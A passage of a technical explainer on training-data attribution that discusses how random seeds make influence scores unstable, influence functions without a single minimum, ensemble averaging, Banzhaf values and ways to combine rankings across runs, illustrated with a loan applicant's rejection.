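| Without Q | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.025 | 0.10 |

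Q has a larger expected influence than P, but removing Q never changes the decision. P has an expected influence of zero, yet one of the four networks trained without it approves the applicant. This could happen if P is the only file from someone with the applicant's unusual pattern of income. The networks trained with P all learn similar things about such people, while the decision of each network trained without it depends on its random starting weights.

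Mlodozeniec and colleagues found such a case in an artificial regression problem with one input. Removing one data point shifted the average prediction most. Removing a neighbouring point shifted the average modestly but sharply increased the spread of the predictions, so the neighbouring point ranked first by Wasserstein distance.

They also checked how often the measures disagree. They drew 20 random subsets from each of two datasets, MNIST and a dataset on the strength of concrete mixtures. Each subset left out a tenth of the data, and they trained 50 networks on it. The top tenths of the subsets ranked by the size of the shift in the mean and by Wasserstein distance overlapped by 47% on the concrete data and 54% on MNIST. For the rankings by mean and by variance, the overlap was only 8% and 11%, about what chance would give. Noise may explain part of that, because a variance estimated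 from 50 networks is typically off by about 20%, enough to hide a small real change. Some of the changes in variance were probably real, though, since one attribution method could predict them.

### Influence functions without a single minimum

That method was unrolled differentiation, which tracks the effect of a data weight through every step of training, as MAGIC does. It requires a lot of computation, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that influence functions approximate it after long training. This is a new justification for influence functions, whose usual derivation assumes the loss has only one minimum.

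A network with a single weight shows the idea. Let $r_t$ be the rate at which the weight at step $t$ changes as one training example loses its place in the data. With step size $\eta$, curvature $h$ of the training loss and gradient $g$ of the example's own loss, each step updates the rate to

$$r_{t+1}=(1-\eta h)\,r_t+\eta g$$

The factor $1-\eta h$ shrinks the effect of earlier steps, because training keeps moving the weight back towards the minimum, while $\eta g$ adds the effect of the current step. With $\eta=0.1$, $h=2$ and $g=1$, the rate goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.18 and 0.244, and eventually settles at $g/h=0.5$. With many weights, the same reasoning leads to $H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_i;\theta)$, the central expression in influence functions.

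In a real run, an example adds to the rate only when it is in the batch, but these fluctuations average out if the step size shrinks at a suitable pace. Different runs may end in different valleys of the loss, and the formula describes how the bottom of each valley moves. An analyst can therefore train 50 networks on all the data, add the predicted shift to each, and use the results to approximate 50 networks trained without the example.

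The proof assumes that every run ends at a local minimum and that the example's gradient has no component along directions in which the training loss is flat. Otherwise, nothing would pull the weights back along those directions, and the effect would keep growing. Even under these assumptions, the rate can contain a part along the flat directions that depends on the run's history, and influence functions leave this part out. It was negligible for a small network trained on the concrete data, and the two methods' predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training.

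This connects two approximations, but it doesn't establish how close either comes to real retraining. Moving each network within its own valley also can't represent a change in how many runs end in each valley. Suppose 80% of runs end in a valley where the network rejects the applicant, but only 50% do without file P. Shifting each network slightly may then miss P's main effect. A further theorem shows that influence functions give the best small shift when trained networks concentrate on the settings with the lowest loss. But it assumes that the removed example's loss is the same at all those settings, which excludes cases where removing it would favour one valley over another.

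### Tests with up to 500 seeds

Researchers have often found almost no correlation between predicted and actual leave-one-out effects in neural networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute this to noise from the random seed. They trained 500 networks on the concrete data, each with a different seed, then removed each of four examples in turn and retrained with the same seeds. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs on a query was close to zero for individual networks, but for outputs averaged over seeds it approached 0.9 as the number of seeds rose into the hundreds.

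The need for so many seeds fits K and Søgaard's result, in which 20 networks were far too few. However, a correlation over four removed examples is weak evidence, because four unrelated pairs of normally distributed values have a correlation of 0.9 or more about 5% of the time.

Another experiment compared average influence with single-run influence for choosing which data to delete. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained ten vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with different seeds and used influence functions to find the 5,000 images whose removal should most reduce the loss on held-out data. In one version, they retrained each network with its original seed, leaving out the images on its own list. In the other, all ten networks shared a list based on the average influence. Both versions improved accuracy over training on all the images, but the shared list improved it more on average.

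They reason that if single-run scores were perfect, each network's own list would be at least as good as a shared one, so influence functions must work better as estimates of the average. The comparison puts single-run attribution at an unnecessary disadvantage, because deleting the images, instead of giving them zero weight, also changes the batches. The result supports averaging for someone who will delete the data and retrain. It doesn't test the explanation of one rejection, because both lists were chosen for their effect on performance over a whole held-out set.

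### The cost of an ensemble

Averaging true leave-one-out influence over 20 seeds would take the lender about a million training runs. Averaging estimated scores takes 20 runs, plus computing the scores in each network. Park and colleagues build this averaging into TRAK and report that it significantly improves the scores. They train each network on a different random subset of the data to approximate an example's average leave-one-out influence over many possible datasets. This differs slightly from its influence in the lender's particular dataset, but Park and colleagues' tests with full training sets suggest that the scores still predict well in that case.

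More networks bring diminishing returns, and Vary and colleagues give a way to forecast them. Let $c$ be the variance of a method's own noise divided by the variance of its noise-free predictions. An ensemble of $E$ networks should have a correlation with the true average outputs of

$$\rho_E=\rho_K\sqrt{\frac{1+c/K}{1+c/E}}$$

where $\rho_K$ is the correlation for a smaller ensemble of $K$. If $c=4$ and two networks give a correlation of 0.20, 20 networks should give 0.32, while an unlimited number would give only 0.35. The lender might well stop at 20. Forecasts from two networks were within 0.008 of the measured scores on CIFAR-10 and QNLI and within 0.005 on WikiText-2, except that the noisiest version of TRAK needed five networks on CIFAR-10.

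*Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* (2024) describes substitutes for fully independent networks that keep similar accuracy while cutting training time by up to 80%, attribution time by up to 60% and storage by up to 80%. A single substitute may not achieve all three maximum reductions.

The number of networks needed depends on the purpose. In a test on artificial data, Caraker and colleagues needed about 25 models before the variation in their averaged scores for input features fell to around 1%. For training examples, the number depends on the noise. In K and Søgaard's results, 20 networks are plenty for some methods, but 2,000 would barely be enough for one.

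### A valuation rule that tolerates noise

Wang and Jia take another route. Instead of averaging a noisy quantity over more seeds, they choose a definition of an example's value to overall accuracy that noise disturbs less. The Shapley value gives each size of subset the same total weight. The Banzhaf value, which comes from the theory of voting, gives every subset the same weight:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\big[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)\big]$$

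Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ training examples and $U(S)$ is the accuracy after training on $S$. Wang and Jia prove that, within a broad family of such rules, the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin against noise, because a rule with unequal weights is easily disrupted by noise in the few subsets that count most. As before, $\tau$ is the smallest difference that makes two examples clearly distinct. For ten examples, the safety margin is $\tau$ for leave-one-out values, about $5.8\tau$ for the Shapley value and $16\tau$ for the Banzhaf value.

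For $n$ examples, the Banzhaf margin is $2^{n/2-1}\tau$. It grows with $n$ because Wang and Jia measure the disturbance over the scores of all $2^n$ subsets together. If noise of size $\sigma$ affects every score, the total disturbance is $2^{n/2}\sigma$, so the guarantee holds only when $\sigma$ is below $\tau/2$. Leave-one-out values are far less robust, because the noise they can tolerate per score shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows.

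Wang and Jia valued 20 CIFAR-10 images in five runs with different seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out values, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value. The Banzhaf value's advantage probably comes partly from how they estimate it. They train networks on many random subsets, then estimate an image's value as the average accuracy of the networks trained with it minus the average accuracy of those trained without it. Every training run contributes to the estimate for every image, so each estimate averages over many seeds as well as many subsets.

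Stable values were again only moderately informative. In a test on 13 datasets, Wang and Jia gave a tenth of the examples wrong labels, then flagged the tenth with the lowest values. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, and flagging at random would score about 0.10. On CIFAR-10, the Banzhaf value scored 0.22, the Shapley value 0.15 and leave-one-out values 0.09. The Banzhaf value scored highest on six of the 13 datasets.

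An analyst could apply the same rule to the applicant by replacing accuracy with the margin for rejection. Each random subset contains about half of the files, so the results would be close to the weights in *Datamodels*, which also come from networks trained on random halves. With 10,000 networks whose margins have a standard deviation of 1, each file's value would have a standard error of 0.02. These values would be stable, but they would measure a file's average effect in datasets half the size of the lender's, not its effect in the full dataset.

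### Smaller and larger networks

Averaging over many training runs would take less compute if small networks could replace large ones, which requires that the same data matter to both. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of 40 to 760 million parameters on ten selections of text and compared their losses on six test sets. Changing the training text generally affected a 57-million-parameter model and the largest model in similar ways, although the small one used 175 times less compute. At 40 million parameters, the agreement was much weaker on two of the test sets. Agreement also varied between individual test questions, which matters when explaining a single output.

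Those experiments changed whole selections of text, whereas Khaddaj and colleagues studied individual training examples. They calculated TRAK scores in image networks of many widths and checked how well each set of scores predicted the widest network's outputs. On ImageNet, using networks 1,000 times smaller lowered the LDS only from 0.21 to 0.19. On CIFAR-10, the LDS dropped sharply only with even smaller networks.

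Small networks can therefore replace large ones for this purpose with little loss of accuracy, although accuracy was already low with the large ones. Khaddaj and colleagues put the low LDS down to current attribution methods and to the randomness of training. A similar LDS doesn't guarantee similar lists of influential examples, because two sets of attribution scores that each have a correlation of about 0.2 with the truth could be almost unrelated to each other. Khaddaj and colleagues show images for which the most helpful and most harmful examples largely overlap across network sizes. Finding out whether size matters more than the seed would require measuring this overlap for many queries and comparing it with the overlap between seeds at one size.

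### Making one list from many runs

The applicant needs one short list, and the analyst can combine the runs in several ways to produce it. Suppose that four files matter, five runs give the influences below, and every run starts with a margin of 0.5 for rejection. Suppose also that the analyst lists two files per run, and that the effect of removing several files is the sum of their individual effects.

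| File | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean | Runs in which it makes the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 3 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1 |

Ranking by mean score selects A and B. Removing them lowers the average margin to −0.2, so the pair would pass a test based on the average, such as the one data support uses. But removing them flips the decision only in run 1, the one run where A has a huge effect. The mean is the right basis for pricing A or estimating total harm, but it can mislead an applicant who will be judged by a single new network.

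Counting how often each file makes the list selects B and C, whose removal flips three runs out of five. Counting limits the effect of one extreme run, but it ignores how large the influences are. It can also split the count between near-copies, so that each makes the list in only half of the runs. Counting works less well for minimal removal sets, because frequent members may come from different sets. In the earlier example with $a$, $a'$, $b$ and $c$, removing either $\{a,a'\}$ or $\{b,c\}$ flips the prediction at offset 0, but removing $\{a,b\}$ does not.

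Keeping only the files that appear in every run leaves B, which flips nothing by itself. As in the privacy audits, the list can only shrink as runs are added. Wang and Jia ranked images by leave-one-out and by Shapley values. With either method, and for every $k$ they tried up to 50, fewer than 10% of the images in the top $k$ per cent stayed there in all five runs. The list is useful for identifying a few files that almost certainly matter, for instance when deciding which records to check for errors first.

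The flip rate is the share of new training runs in which removing a set flips the decision. It comes closest to what the applicant wants to know. Because it applies to a whole set, it accounts for duplicates and how far the margin has to fall. Nobody can measure it for every possible set, but an analyst can use mean scores and frequencies to propose a few candidates and then retrain without each. Like any removal test, this takes many retrainings, and they need to use different seeds from those used to choose the candidates.

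### When no network behaves like the average

The average influence over many runs may not describe any network that people use. Suppose that a file raises the margin by 0.4 in half of the runs and lowers it by 0.4 in the other half. Its expected influence is zero, although it matters in every network. Averaging over more runs doesn't solve this problem. The highest correlation that Lee and colleagues found between rankings from different seeds was 0.08. At that correlation, the formula for averages predicts that two groups of about 100 runs each would produce rankings with a correlation of 0.9, which an analyst might call stable. But either group's ranking would have a correlation of less than 0.3 with the ranking from any one run.

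Reporting more than the mean partly solves this problem. The lender could state that the file helped the applicant in half of the runs and hurt the applicant in the other half, or could give the flip rate. Either would accurately describe the training procedure, which matters more than the current network to a lender who retrains every month.

The lender could also base the decision on the average margin of 20 networks. A file's influence on the decision is then exactly the mean of its influences on the 20 networks, and the seed matters much less. In the earlier example, 23% of single networks approved the applicant, but fewer than one in 1,000 groups of 20 would.

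Related evidence comes from explanations based on input features. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) includes tests on German Credit, a public dataset of loan applicants. Two separately trained networks' explanations of the same decision shared little more than one top-ranked feature on average. Across the study's datasets, explanations became more alike as the ensembles got larger. The lender would have to pay for 20 times as much training, and the change wouldn't help an applicant whom a single network had already rejected.

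The objection is strongest when a developer trains a model only once, as with a very large language model. Nobody will train it with the other seeds, so the average covers networks that will never exist. The developer may still want to use the average to choose data for the next model, but that model will probably differ in size and training data as well as seed.
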